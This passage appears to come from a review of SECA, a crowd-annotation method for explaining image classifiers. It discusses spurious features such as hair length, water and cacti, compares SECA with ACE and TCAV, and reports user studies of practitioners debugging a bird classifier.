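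The experiments also can't show how many of the other concepts in the table, such as the shirts and long hair that appeared alongside the coloured dates, are wrong. Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully evaluate whether SECA's list is complete without an exact record of what a model has learned.

### The classifier with nothing planted

For the classifier trained on ordinary photographs, the strongest concepts were about hair length. In one sample of 300 images, annotators recorded long hair in 51% of the pictures that the classifier labelled female and 5% of those it labelled male, for a V of 0.50. Short hair was associated with the male label. Ears and necks were too, but much more weakly, with V values of 0.24 and 0.21 in another sample. Balayn and colleagues note that women's hair often covers both.

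With equal numbers in each class, long hair alone would predict the classifier's answer for only about 73% of the pictures.

The ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. Across the samples in the thesis, "long" scored between 0.48 and 0.58 and "short" between 0.37 and 0.61, but hair length was at or near the top of the ranking each time.

Balayn and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied mainly on the stereotype of long and short hair rather than on people's build. The table supports the claim that it used hair better than the claim that it used hair length, which the annotators may have added themselves. Lengthening or shortening the hair in the same photographs would test whether length matters, but nobody reports trying this.

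Dark hair was also prominent in the results. In the sample where long hair alone scored 0.50 for women and short hair alone scored 0.44 for men, "black hair AND long hair" scored 0.47 for women and "black hair AND short hair" scored 0.44 for men. Adding the colour improved neither score, as one would expect if nearly everyone in the pictures had dark hair. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to low diversity in a dataset collected entirely in Hong Kong. Liu and colleagues do not name a city when they describe the collection, so the explanation rests on Balayn and colleagues' account.

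The scores give little reason to think that the classifier uses dark hair to tell women from men. The practical concern, unlike the one about length, is that its training data probably included few people with blond or grey hair, and its accuracy on them is unknown. An auditor would need photographs from another source to measure that accuracy.

Balayn and colleagues also ran ACE, an automatic method that cuts images into patches, groups similar ones and estimates how much each group matters to a class. People still have to work out what the patches in each group have in common. For this classifier, ACE mostly returned colours and surfaces, such as grey pavement for women and white shirts or backgrounds for men. SECA left grey out because annotators had recorded it in both classes, in 59% of the female images and 68% of the male ones. Neither result is necessarily wrong because, as Soilis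 points out, ACE is meant to find what matters to a class, while SECA is meant to find what distinguishes one class from another. If pavement affected both classes equally, SECA would not report it.

### From a query to a different training set

An auditor who suspected hair length from the start could enter "long hair" and read off the score and the percentages. Balayn and colleagues use almost this question to illustrate their method. The auditor might then ask whether ears matter in themselves or only because short hair exposes them. Answering this would mean comparing pictures with and without a recorded ear among people with short hair, and the auditor would soon have too few pictures. In the sample where "short" scored 0.61, annotators recorded it in only 9% of the female images, which would be about 13 out of 150.

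If the auditor judges hair length to be an unintended feature, the developer can change the training set so that it no longer predicts the label. Consider an invented collection of 2,000 photographs:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Long hair | 600 | 50 |
| Short hair | 400 | 950 |
| Kept, long hair | 50 | 50 |
| Kept, short hair | 400 | 400 |

In the reduced set, one person in nine in each class has long hair, so hair length alone gives no information about gender. However, this reduction removes 1,100 of the 2,000 photographs, because so few of the men have long hair. The developer could instead collect more pictures of such men, or give the existing ones more weight during training. All these options require hair-length labels for the training photographs, and SECA's 300 annotated images are far too few to cover them.

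After retraining, the developer should measure accuracy separately for long-haired women, short-haired women, long-haired men and short-haired men. Overall accuracy could be high even if the error rate were high among long-haired men, who made up only 50 of the original 2,000. The separate figures still depend on the gender labels that Liu and colleagues assigned to people in surveillance images. The labellers may also have used hair as a cue, especially for people seen from behind. If they labelled a long-haired man as a woman, a classifier that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

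Balayn and colleagues left such repairs to future work, so there is no evidence that rebalancing would have worked for this classifier. The classifier might have switched to relying on clothing, and the developer would have to compute and annotate new saliency maps to find out.

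## Fish and vehicle classifiers, and the cost of annotation

In most of the pedestrian experiments, the researchers printed the unintended feature onto the photographs. ImageNet photographs already contain such features. Its great white sharks are almost always in the sea, its tench (a freshwater fish) usually appear with an angler in front of grass or trees, and its lobsters often lie on a plate. Balayn and colleagues tested SECA on these three classes, using 4,500 photographs, and on ambulances and moving vans, using 3,000.

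For each task they compared two versions of a network: a pretrained one that had learned all thousand ImageNet classes, and a fine-tuned one that had been trained further on only the three animals or the two vehicles. They expected the extra training to make the network rely more on the background, which makes sense. The sea is little help in telling a great white shark from a tiger shark or a hammerhead, but it could be nearly enough to separate sharks from tench and lobsters.

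### Anglers, plates and the sea

These are the main scores (Cramér's V) for the animals, from 300 annotated photographs:

| Concept | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Lobster claw | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Tench body | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Shark body | 0.82 | not listed |
| Shark fin | 0.69 | not listed |
| Water | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Face | not listed | 0.65 |
| Grass | not listed | 0.58 |
| Trees | not listed | 0.47 |
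| Plate | 0.31 (white plate) | 0.35 |

The fine-tuned column is much as expected, with water for the sharks; faces, grass and trees for the tench; and plates for the lobsters. Balayn and colleagues write that SECA did not identify the background concepts as relevant for the pretrained network, but their own results contradict this, listing water at 0.60 and white plates at 0.31 for it.

Neither score is negligible. With three classes of equal size, a concept that annotators record in a share $p$ of one class's images, and never in the others, scores

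$$V = \sqrt{\frac{2p}{3-p}}$$

If water appeared only in the maps for sharks, annotators would have recorded it in about 46% of the pretrained network's shark maps (a score of 0.60) and about 59% of the fine-tuned network's (a score of 0.70).

The evidence for a larger change is that faces, grass and trees appear only in the fine-tuned column. But the published lists leave out some concepts that scored well above 0.2. For example, the fine-tuned network's list contains no part of a shark, although the same paper elsewhere reports scores of around 0.65 for shark-related concepts in that network. Grass could therefore be missing from the pretrained list without having scored low. The only direct evidence that grass scored low is the statement that is wrong about water and plates. The results fit a shift towards the background, but they don't establish how big it was.

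Other researchers can check part of this, because Balayn (2023) released the photographs, annotations and saliency maps in *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models*. The release includes the maps of only one model, so anyone repeating the comparison between two networks would have to annotate a second set.

SECA also found differences between two network designs. Inception V3 and VGG16 shared seven of their ten strongest concepts, though in a different order. Shark fins and tench heads were only on Inception V3's list, while the shark's head scored higher for VGG16. Nobody had planted these differences, so there is no known answer to compare them with.

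Whether the background concepts are faults depends on how people will use the classifier. Balayn and colleagues remark that looking at water to recognise a shark could be reasonable. It would be less reasonable if the classifier had to recognise sharks in a fish market. Relying on an angler's face is harder to defend, because anglers also hold up other fish. The researchers did not paint out the face to test how much it matters.

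### What AND and NOT add for ambulances

For the fine-tuned vehicle classifier, the strongest concept was "light" at 0.61, followed by "blue light" at 0.53, "cross" at 0.39 and "road" at 0.32. For the pretrained network, "stripe" came first at 0.50, and "orange stripe" scored 0.38. Apart from "road", these are mostly features that identify a vehicle as an ambulance. Neither list includes the blue sky that worried the hypothetical auditor, but the lists are incomplete, so the auditor would still need to enter that query.

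Many of the listed concepts are combinations:

| Network | Combination | Score | Best single part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | window AND stripe | 0.50 | stripe, 0.50 |
| Pretrained | stripe AND side of vehicle | 0.46 | stripe, 0.50 |
| Pretrained | stripe AND mirror | 0.44 | stripe, 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned | blue light AND grey side of vehicle | 0.45 | blue light, 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned | light AND cross | 0.39 | light, 0.61 |

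None of these combinations scores higher than its highest-scoring part. Every vehicle has windows, mirrors and sides, so adding one of these to "stripe" mainly reduces the number of images that match. The combinations are more useful as descriptions. The side of the vehicle with a coloured stripe pointed to an ambulance, while the side with the chassis pointed to a van. This shows an auditor that the network uses the side of the vehicle in both classes and distinguishes them by the other part. For ambulances, the association rules gave a longer combination of a white side, a black tyre and an orange stripe.

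The NOT operator is useful for vans because they have few markings of their own. Balayn and colleagues report that having neither stripes nor a flashing light was associated with vans, with a score of 0.47. Again the combination doesn't improve the score, because "NOT stripe" alone must score 0.50, the same as "stripe". Combinations mattered more for the pedestrian photographs with printed city names, where no single concept was enough to identify the class.

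The paper also associates vans with having stripes but no light, at 0.44, which is probably a mistake. If the classes are of equal size, both van figures can be right only if annotators recorded no light in more than two thirds of the vans, and "light" alone would then score at least 0.7. But the highest score for this network was 0.50, for "stripe". The numbers would fit if stripes without a light were associated with ambulances, as stripes are in general. V doesn't show which class a feature is associated with, so this kind of error is easy to make and hard to notice.

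### What the automatic method found and missed

Balayn and colleagues compared SECA with ACE, which finds concepts without annotators. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, designed it to work through one class at a time, in four steps:

1. Software cuts 50 photographs of the class into segments of similar colour and texture. It does this three times per photograph, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects as well as parts and textures.
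2. Each segment is enlarged to the size of a normal input, with grey filling the empty space, and goes through the network. The activity in one of the later layers serves as a description of the segment.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the segments into 25 groups by these descriptions. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group and discards groups that are too small or come from too few photographs.
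4. TCAV scores each remaining group.

For the last step, TCAV finds the direction $v_C$ in the layer's activity that separates the group's segments from random images. It then checks, for each photograph $x$ of class $k$, whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activity and $h_k$ is the rest of the network, the score is

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

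where $X_k$ is the set of photographs. A score of 1 means that the step would raise the class score for every photograph, but not by how much. Many concepts can therefore tie at 1, and the numbers are not comparable with Cramér's V.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes and found, surprisingly, that the most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked. In another test, they pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image, and the network still named the right class more than 80% of the time for 20 of the classes. This is stronger evidence than an association in a table that the network uses these concepts.

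ACE was much less informative on the animals and vehicles. For the fine-tuned animal classifier, it returned only "white or light grey" and "white or beige", which may have come from plates, faces or hands, but the segments didn't show which. It missed the water, grass and trees. It did better on the pretrained network, where it found orange lobsters, grey sharks and white dishes. For the vehicles, it mostly returned wheels, bumpers, chassis and roads, many of which matter to both classes. ACE can't express NOT, and it could find "stripe AND light" only if the two appeared side by side in one segment.

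The researchers who built SECA also decided what ACE's groups showed, and kept a group only if they recognised the same concept in at least five of ten example segments. One group they found ambiguous contained grey water, a grey shark fin and a grey shark belly, so its concept could be either "shark" or "grey".

Later evidence suggests they were being fair. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to judge concepts from ten ImageNet classes. Participants found 46% of ACE's concepts recognisable. They matched a highlighted region to the right concept, out of five from the same class, 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The study's own method, which segments photographs with a newer program trained on outlines approved by people, reached 67% and 70% on these two measures. Its concepts for the class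 "tailed frog" included human hands.

Ghorbani and colleagues had reported much better results for ACE. Their 30 participants picked the odd image out of six 99% of the time. This shows only that the segments in a group look alike, but an auditor also has to name them. When participants described a group in one word, only 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

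The filtering in the third step is a more serious problem for an audit. Fifty photographs cut three ways yield 7,250 segments, and ACE keeps at most 1,000. It keeps a group that comes from a quarter of the photographs or fewer only if the group has more than 100 segments. The copyright tag in the PASCAL horse photographs would appear in roughly ten out of 50, so ACE would almost certainly have discarded it, because those ten would have to contribute an average of more than ten segments each showing the tag.

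### How many images to annotate

SECA avoids some of these problems by paying people to look at the maps, so its cost depends on how many maps they need to see. To find out, Balayn and colleagues annotated 800 images for each task. They treated the results from 400 of these as the reference, drew smaller samples from the other 400, and repeated this ten times. *Recall* is the share of the reference concepts that a smaller sample also finds. *Precision* is the share of the concepts found in the smaller sample that are also in the reference. For the pretrained animal classifier, the results were:

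| Images annotated | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | finds the concepts with V above 0.4 | between 0.93 and 1 |
| 200 | at least 0.90 for V above 0.2 | 0.93 |
| 300 | close to 1 for V above 0.2 | 0.90 |

Precision falls as the sample grows because weaker associations become statistically significant, and these differ from one sample to the next. Most of the wrong concepts had a V below 0.2. The estimates of V improved quickly, with the average error falling from 0.2 with 20 images to 0.026 with 300.

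On these figures, 100 images are enough to find tench bodies, water and grass, but an auditor looking for something as weak as the plates would need 200 or 300. The other tasks gave similar curves, though the pedestrian classifier needed about 20 more images. Balayn and colleagues expect tasks with many more classes to need more images. They tested only two or three classes at a time, while ImageNet has a thousand.

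With three classes, chance associations are also more likely to reach the 0.2 cut-off. At 300 images, a V of 0.2 has a p-value of about 0.0025, around five times the value with two classes.

The figures measure whether the method gives consistent results. The reference came from the same kind of maps, annotated by the same people with the same vocabulary. If the maps extended past the fish onto the angler's shirt, both samples would contain "shirt", and it would count as correct. A precision of 0.90 therefore doesn't mean that the classifier uses 90% of the listed concepts.

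### Coarse and fine labels

Annotators can also save effort by writing less specific words. Balayn and colleagues merged their labels for the fine-tuned animal classifier to see what would be lost:

| Labels | Examples of concepts and scores |
|---|---|
| Coarse | lobster 0.95, tench 0.92, background AND lobster 0.89, tench AND background 0.88, shark 0.83 |
| Medium | tench body 0.89, lobster claw 0.85, water 0.70, beige human body part 0.63, food 0.46 |
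| Fine | tench body 0.90, lobster claw 0.83, water 0.70, face 0.65, grass 0.58, plate 0.35 |

The coarse labels show that the network uses both the animals and something in the background. They don't show what is in the background, so an auditor couldn't decide whether using it was acceptable and a developer wouldn't know which photographs to replace. Medium labels are detailed enough for the auditor to decide, and fine labels are more useful for repairs. For example, fine labels show that the human body part most associated with tench is the face. Finer colour words made no difference.

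However, fine-grained labels can distort the ranking. At the medium level, the shark-related concepts scored about 0.65 or lower, below water at 0.70. An auditor would conclude that water mattered more than the shark. When the researchers merged all the shark concepts, the merged concept scored 0.83, above the background at 0.74.

The formula for three classes shows why. Suppose annotators record a fin in 40% of the shark images, a head in 40% and a body in 40%, independently of one another and never in the other classes. Each part scores 0.55. But 78% of the shark images have at least one of the parts, so "fin OR head OR body" scores 0.84. Water has no parts to name, so its score isn't split across several labels. Balayn and colleagues recommend collecting fine labels and merging them with OR for an overview, which works because an auditor can't split coarse labels later.

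### Forty-two hours of crowd work

The researchers annotated the maps for these results themselves. To find out whether strangers could do it, Balayn and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each task contained ten images with their saliency maps, and three people did each one. A task took 28 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 11. For 300 images, that comes to

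$$\frac{300}{10} \times 3 \times 28 \text{ minutes} = 2{,}520 \text{ minutes} = 42 \text{ hours}$$

Annotating 200 images would take 28 hours, and 100 images would take 14. A company checking one important classifier could spend this much time. But the annotations describe one network's maps. If the developer changes the training set and retrains, the new network has new maps, and checking whether the repair worked takes another 42 hours.

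Workers rated the steps of the task between 3.1 and 3.3 on a scale from 1 (easy) to 5 (difficult). Most workers who finished in under 15 minutes gave only one or two simple annotations per image, while slower workers averaged 2.8 annotations per image. Few people covered all the bright areas.

For the fine-tuned animal classifier, the crowd's results compared with the researchers' own as follows:

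| Labels | Precision | Recall | Average error in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarse | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At the finest level, more than half of the crowd's concepts matched nothing in the researchers' list, and the crowd seemed to miss 39% of that list. Balayn and colleagues attribute most of these mismatches to differences in vocabulary. Where they had written "shellfish" and "sauce", workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid", and the software that compared the lists failed to match them. Workers were often more specific, distinguishing the shark's dorsal fin from its tail fin and naming species of fish that the researchers didn't know. Only a few concepts were actually missing, such as corn and lemons, which were small and in the background.

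This explanation is plausible, and the rise in recall to 1.00 with coarse labels supports it. Precision stayed low at 0.57, but the researchers had merged only their own labels and not the crowd's, which would have left many mismatches. They give examples and state that most of the missing concepts were present under other names, but they did not match the two lists by hand and recalculate the figures, which would have settled the question.

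The vocabulary differences affect SECA's table as well as the comparison, because the same kind of software merges the words when SECA builds it. Workers wrote "boy head", "man head", "woman head" and "human head", and the software put these into two groups, one of which then appeared irrelevant. If the tench pictures with a face were split evenly between two names, the score of 0.65 would become two scores of about 0.44. An average error of 0.18 is nearly as large as the cut-off of 0.2, so a real but weak concept such as the plate could easily be missed.

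The crowd workers found water, grass, trees, human body parts and plates without knowing what to look for, whereas the annotators in the pedestrian experiments knew which features they had planted. So crowd work can establish that a classifier uses the background and roughly which parts of it, but someone has to clean up the vocabulary by hand before it can be used to rank concepts or rule out weak ones.

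### Letting people group the maps

In an earlier study, *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), people did the grouping that SECA does with software. The researchers trained a small network to imitate a bird species classifier's scores using five internal features per species instead of 4,096. They made a saliency map for each feature that contributed noticeably to a prediction, which gave about 1,500 maps for 691 photographs of 12 species. Five annotators saw all the maps for a species together, sorted them into groups that made sense to them, and named the groups. They could leave out maps that meant nothing to them.

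For most species, the annotators left about 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed. They largely agreed on which ones, since most maps had a name from either all five annotators or none. Some of the unnamed maps marked the edge of the image or a patch of background with no clear meaning. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues regard such maps as possible warnings about the classifier. This is reasonable, since the network that recognised aeroplanes by the padding at the image border would have produced maps like these. SECA doesn't let annotators skip a map they can't make sense of, because its software requires at least one box, with a type and an attribute, for every image.

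The annotators agreed much more on the groups than on the names. For each pair of annotators, the researchers matched one person's groups with the other's as well as possible. On average, 78% of the maps that both had named fell into matching groups, and this rose to 91% when one group could match several smaller ones. But the share of matched maps whose two names meant the same thing ranged from 30% for one species to 98% for another. For example, one person could write "eye" where another wrote "head and wing". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues conclude that the names should not be trusted to mean the same thing across annotators.

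This suggests that SECA's crowd workers might do better if they sorted the maps first and then named each group once. Sorting by sight would avoid mistakes such as grouping a lobster's antenna with network equipment. But each worker would need to see hundreds of maps together, which is harder to divide into small paid tasks than looking at ten images at a time.

### Naming by guessing

SECA's annotators see the whole photograph, which can influence what they write about the marked part. Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, dealt with this by hiding everything the map didn't mark and turning the labelling into an online game. Players see the marked part of a photograph, guess the photograph's class from a list, and then type in the features that helped them. If they can't guess, they can uncover more of the picture up to five times, but they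 lose points for doing so.

The maps are also more detailed than SECA's. Each layer of an image network produces many small *feature maps*, which show where the layer responds to a learned pattern. Software groups the feature maps that respond to the same area and merges each group into one saliency map. The saliency maps show what the network detects at each of nine layers and how much each area contributes to the prediction. In a photograph of a church, the steeple, cross and roof became more prominent in the deeper layers.

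This detail requires a lot of annotation. Fifty photographs, five from each of ten classes, produced 1,954 maps for 210 players to label, or about 39 maps per photograph, compared with one in SECA. At the same rate, 300 photographs would need more than 11,700 maps. The summary for each class is therefore based on five photographs, all of which the network had classified correctly.

Even so, the summary for tench included "person". *Interpretable Network Visualizations* confirmed with TCAV, using 20 to 30 example pictures, that the concept raised the score for tench. The classifier, the classes and the people labelling the maps were all different from those in the SECA experiments. Since both studies used ImageNet photographs, their agreement is good evidence that networks learn from these photographs to associate tench with people.

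Players name whatever helps them guess, which is a drawback when the game is used for audits. One map for the church class mainly marked the sky, but players labelled it "steeple" and "cross". Sky is a poor clue to a church, so players uncover more of the picture until they see a better clue, then write that down. A person often wouldn't use an unintended feature to recognise the class, so players tend not to give the labels an auditor most needs.

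In a survey, 165 people rated these explanations as more informative than ordinary saliency maps made with Grad-CAM (5.8 versus 5.0 out of 7). The two did not differ significantly in how understandable, useful or trustworthy people found them. The survey collected opinions and did not test whether anyone could find a fault.

Some of the same researchers have since dropped the labelling. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues cut patches from the areas the network responds to and let software group them, much as ACE does. People only tested whether the groups made sense, by matching a patch to one of three groups. The 216 participants scored 95%, compared with 69% for an earlier method that crops patches at fixed sizes. But the groups have no names. For the class "volcano", the software merged two groups that both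 contained clouds and smoke, and an auditor would still have to decide whether the network had learned to use the clouds or the smoke.

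## Practitioners looking for faults in a bird classifier

A table of named concepts helps only if readers can recognise the classifier's faults from it. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 machine-learning practitioners look for such faults. Each had one hour to decide whether a classifier for ten species of bird was ready for use, with an interface that combined saliency maps with concepts from SECA. The researchers had planted unintended features in the training pictures, so they knew some of the faults in advance.

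The practitioners first read a short scenario in which a company wants to help bird lovers identify the birds they see. An intern collected pictures through Google, used them to retrain a network already trained on ImageNet, and then left. The practitioners have to say whether the company can deploy the classifier and, if not, what to improve and how.

### The planted features

These are the main examples:

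| Species | Planted feature | How the researchers planted it | Does it cause errors in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gila woodpecker | cactus | A cactus in all its training pictures and in no others | Yes, because some test pictures have no cactus |
| Pine grosbeak | red | Training pictures that show mainly the red males | Yes, because the females are yellow |
| Monk parakeet | green | No other green bird in the training pictures | Not necessarily |
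| Hooded merganser (a duck) | water | Water in its pictures only, in training and test alike | No |

Red and green are real features of the birds but are not enough to identify the species. The cactus and the water are not part of the bird. Deciding whether either is a fault still takes judgement, and Balayn and colleagues concede that the relevance of the cactus is ambiguous.

The last column matters most for an audit. The classifier can misclassify a woodpecker pictured without a cactus, and that visible error leads people to the cause. The merganser pictures produce no such errors because the test set has the same flaw as the training set.

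Balayn and colleagues explain how they selected the pictures, but they don't report directly checking that the classifier used each planted feature, for example by covering the cactus and seeing whether the prediction changed.

### The interface

The interface had five pages, and the researchers told the practitioners that they could use them in any order.

One page showed the *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true species and a column for each predicted species. Correct predictions are on the diagonal, and each cell off the diagonal is a particular kind of mistake. Clicking on the cell for pine grosbeaks misclassified as American goldfinches opened four columns of pictures with their SmoothGrad maps: grosbeaks mistaken for goldfinches, goldfinches mistaken for grosbeaks, correctly classified grosbeaks, and correctly classified goldfinches. Lists of concepts for the two species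 appeared alongside.

Another page listed concepts for the whole classifier, with three scores for each: the share of pictures in which annotators recorded the concept, the classifier's accuracy on those pictures, and the typicality score. For example, if annotators recorded a cactus in 20 of 100 pictures, and the classifier was right about 5 of those 20, the first two scores were 20% and 25%. A page of expert notes described which features are relevant and irrelevant for recognising each species. A dashboard combined the performance figures, saliency maps and search box.

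On the query page, users could enter concepts, combine them, and limit the search to one species or to wrong predictions. In preliminary interviews, some practitioners had wanted to ask what a classifier would predict if there were no cactus in the picture. The interface couldn't edit pictures, so it let users compare existing pictures with and without a recorded cactus. This is weaker evidence of the cactus's effect than editing it out would give, because the pictures can also differ in other ways, such as light and pose.

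### What the scores include

Practitioners earned one point for identifying a fault and proposing a relevant correction, or half a point for describing the fault well without a correction. They averaged 3.5 points, and the best participants scored 7. Balayn and colleagues report that two thirds of the practitioners were successful, but don't say what score counted as success.

They also don't separate what people found by themselves from what they found with help. The practitioners first explored freely, and the researchers then discussed four specific failures with all of them. An auditor working alone wouldn't have that help. The scoring also had no penalty for wrong answers, so someone who named four real faults would get the same score even if they also named four imaginary ones.

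Six of the practitioners had built an image model once or never, five had less than four years of experience with computer vision, and seven had more. Experienced practitioners generally found more faults. Some beginners found one or none because they didn't know where to start or what corrections were possible. Explaining how other participants had used the interface was enough to get them started.

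However, the plots of the results leave out three of the seven most experienced people, who found fewer than two faults each. Balayn and colleagues explain that these three thought about debugging in a way that didn't fit the interface. They did not want to examine the classifier's features, and one cared only about unanticipated errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. This explains their low scores, but leaving them out makes the experienced group look better than it was. If the average of 3.5 also excludes them, the average for all 18 would be about 3. Their refusal matters because a company could easily assign an audit to someone who sees no point in examining a classifier's features.

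The corrections were often specific. Five people suggested splitting a species into separate classes, for example one for red male grosbeaks and one for yellow females. Three suspected a fault in the image processing, such as pictures too small to show the differences between similar species.

The classifier mistook a single lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker, and almost no one could explain why. Only two people, both experienced, proposed a plausible cause. The others pointed out that they had no second example to compare it with.

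### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The practitioners concentrated on the classifier's mistakes. They opened the cells in the confusion matrix with many errors and tried to work out what had gone wrong. They often forgot that the classifier could rely on a bad feature even for a species it identified with high accuracy. According to Balayn and colleagues, the practitioners did not think of such faults at all until the researchers prompted them.

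Suppose the test set has 50 pictures of mergansers, all on water, and the classifier gets 48 right. Someone who studies only errors will look at two pictures and miss the 48 correctly classified ones, which hold the evidence about whether the classifier relies on the water.

Some people did find faults of this kind. Some found them by chance while investigating an error, because the columns for correct predictions appeared beside the mistakes and the maps there also marked something odd. Others browsed the list of concepts for the whole classifier and were surprised to see "water" or "branch". Others opened the cells on the diagonal, usually starting with the species that had the lowest accuracy, but people who did this would reach the merganser late, if at all. To avoid relying on luck, an audit plan could require people to check the maps and concepts for correct predictions in every class,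 which means ten cells for ten species.

Interviews about ordinary practice show the same habit. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners from industry and public organisations how they would decide whether to deploy a classifier that tells blind people which room they are in. These are probably the preliminary interviews behind the bird interface, since both papers describe 18 practitioners and a scene classifier. The interviewees saw the classifier's accuracy, its confusion matrix and sample pictures. The researchers had again planted faults, such as putting televisions in all the training pictures of living rooms and in no other class.

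Seventeen of the 18 practitioners discussed problems with what the classifier had learned, but mostly to explain its errors. Some said they did not know, or had forgotten, that a correct prediction can depend on a questionable feature. Three quarters of those with at least moderate experience talked about searching for hidden faults only after the interviewer raised the topic. One explained, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore."

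A few interviewees would test the classifier on new pictures that represent its actual use. If the error rate stayed low, they would not call the feature a fault, however strange it looked to a person. This is reasonable when such pictures exist. If bird lovers nearly always photograph mergansers on water, a classifier that relies on the water will serve most of them well. But Balayn and colleagues point out that contracts or privacy can make representative pictures impossible to collect. Even with a good sample, a classifier can have high overall accuracy and still fail on rare cases, such as a merganser on land.

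### How people reached wrong conclusions

Some practitioners in the bird study assumed that the features the maps marked in correct predictions must be good, and concluded that those marked in wrong predictions must be bad. This reasoning can get the features backwards. If the classifier recognises gila woodpeckers by their cactus, the maps for correct predictions will mark the cactus, while the maps for mistakes may mark the wings. A developer who trusted the correct predictions would then try to stop the classifier from using wings. Practitioners were able to reconsider the assumption when the researchers warned them about it.

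Others formed an idea from very few pictures and proposed a correction without checking further. They said afterwards that the lists of concepts could have prevented this, since the lists show how often a feature recurs. But the lists also misled people who picked out an interesting concept that annotators had recorded in only a handful of pictures.

A subtler problem with the two-species comparisons was that a feature can separate two species without mattering much to the classifier overall. Only one participant noticed this. That person then worried constantly that fixing the classifier for one pair of species would break it for another, and got little from the interface.

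Balayn and colleagues also describe a case of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. One participant decided from a few pictures that the classifier relied too much on colour for most species, took pictures of other species as support, and stopped looking for anything else. The idea was partly right, since red and green were planted features, but it was too general to act on without knowing which colours caused trouble for which birds. This was one person out of 18, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

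*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) uses the same term for a different behaviour, measured in much larger samples. In one of its studies, 50 people recruited online saw a bird photograph with a Grad-CAM saliency map and judged whether the classifier's prediction was right. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Participants had no theory of their own to defend, so their behaviour is closer to a general willingness to believe a prediction that comes with an explanation. *HIVE* included no group without maps, so the maps may not have caused that willingness.

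It was clearer in a second task how little the maps helped. People saw maps for four possible species, without the species' names, and had to choose the correct one. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier had been right but only 26.4% when it had been wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. An auditor therefore can't rely on the map to reveal that a prediction is wrong.

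The order in which people see explanations appears to be a smaller problem. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, with two experiments and 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, though there was no classifier. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the box was correct in 60% of the 40 pictures for everyone, but some people saw most of the errors early and others saw most of them late. The order had only small and inconsistent effects on how accurately they placed the box.

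This is encouraging for annotators who check one map at a time against a clear standard. But the practitioners in the bird study had to work out for themselves what a fault would look like, so an early hunch could have influenced them more.

### Questions that few people asked

Only half of the practitioners used active queries. The rest relied on the maps and lists that the interface showed them, which took less effort. Those who wrote queries used them mainly to test a suspicion, such as that a feature appeared only in pictures with a particular mistake. Some compared two queries that differed by one concept. Three people said that queries work best for someone who already knows which features tend to cause problems. One of them worked with X-rays, where a classifier may learn to use part of a pacemaker, and would have liked to query such features directly.

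All but one of the participants preferred pictures to text. The most experienced stayed mostly with saliency maps, which they already knew, while beginners moved more easily between the maps and the lists. Participants sometimes needed both. Several learned from the lists that the classifier associated red with pine grosbeaks, then saw in a single picture that the brightness of the photograph had made an American goldfinch look reddish. The lists could not have shown this, because annotators don't record brightness.

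People also sometimes did not read the expert notes when the notes would have helped. Two people correctly worked out that the classifier had missed the difference in body colour between two woodpecker species. They then did not open the notes for the pine grosbeak and the American goldfinch, so they did not notice the difference between male and female grosbeaks.

Few participants questioned the explanations. Only two asked how the software computed the saliency maps, and nobody considered that some of the bright pixels might be noise. Four doubted the concept lists and pointed out that naming a marked area doesn't show which of its properties the classifier uses. The other 14 had no such doubts, although all worked in machine learning.

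Several practitioners wanted the interface to automate more of the analysis, for example by comparing the concepts with the expert notes and listing the suspicious ones. Balayn and colleagues oppose extensive automation because software would have to settle debatable cases such as the cactus, and people who already trusted the explanations too readily would have another result to accept without question. They favour built-in guidance and warnings about common misreadings. This seems sensible, given how much a brief explanation or warning from the researchers helped.

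The 2023 interviews suggest that rigorous checking is rare in ordinary work too. Most interviewees tested an idea by retraining the classifier with a correction and seeing whether it improved. Only three described a more direct test, such as covering everything in a kitchen picture except the white areas to see whether the score for "kitchen" rose. Almost all the explanations they used were saliency maps. They used them to find problems in the data, to judge from the general shape of the bright areas whether the network had learned anything, to make a last check before deployment, and to reassure clients. A last check or a client presentation is a bad time to discover that a classifier uses water, because by then the developers have usually decided that it works.

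### Letting people edit the bird

The bird interface could not show what would happen without the cactus. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tried out a design that lets people change the picture. Their 24 participants ranged from beginners to experts in both machine learning and birds. They saw three kinds of explanation, each in four versions:

- a static version
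- one with a slider that hides less important parts
- one that names a part of the bird, or shows where it is, when the user points at the explanation
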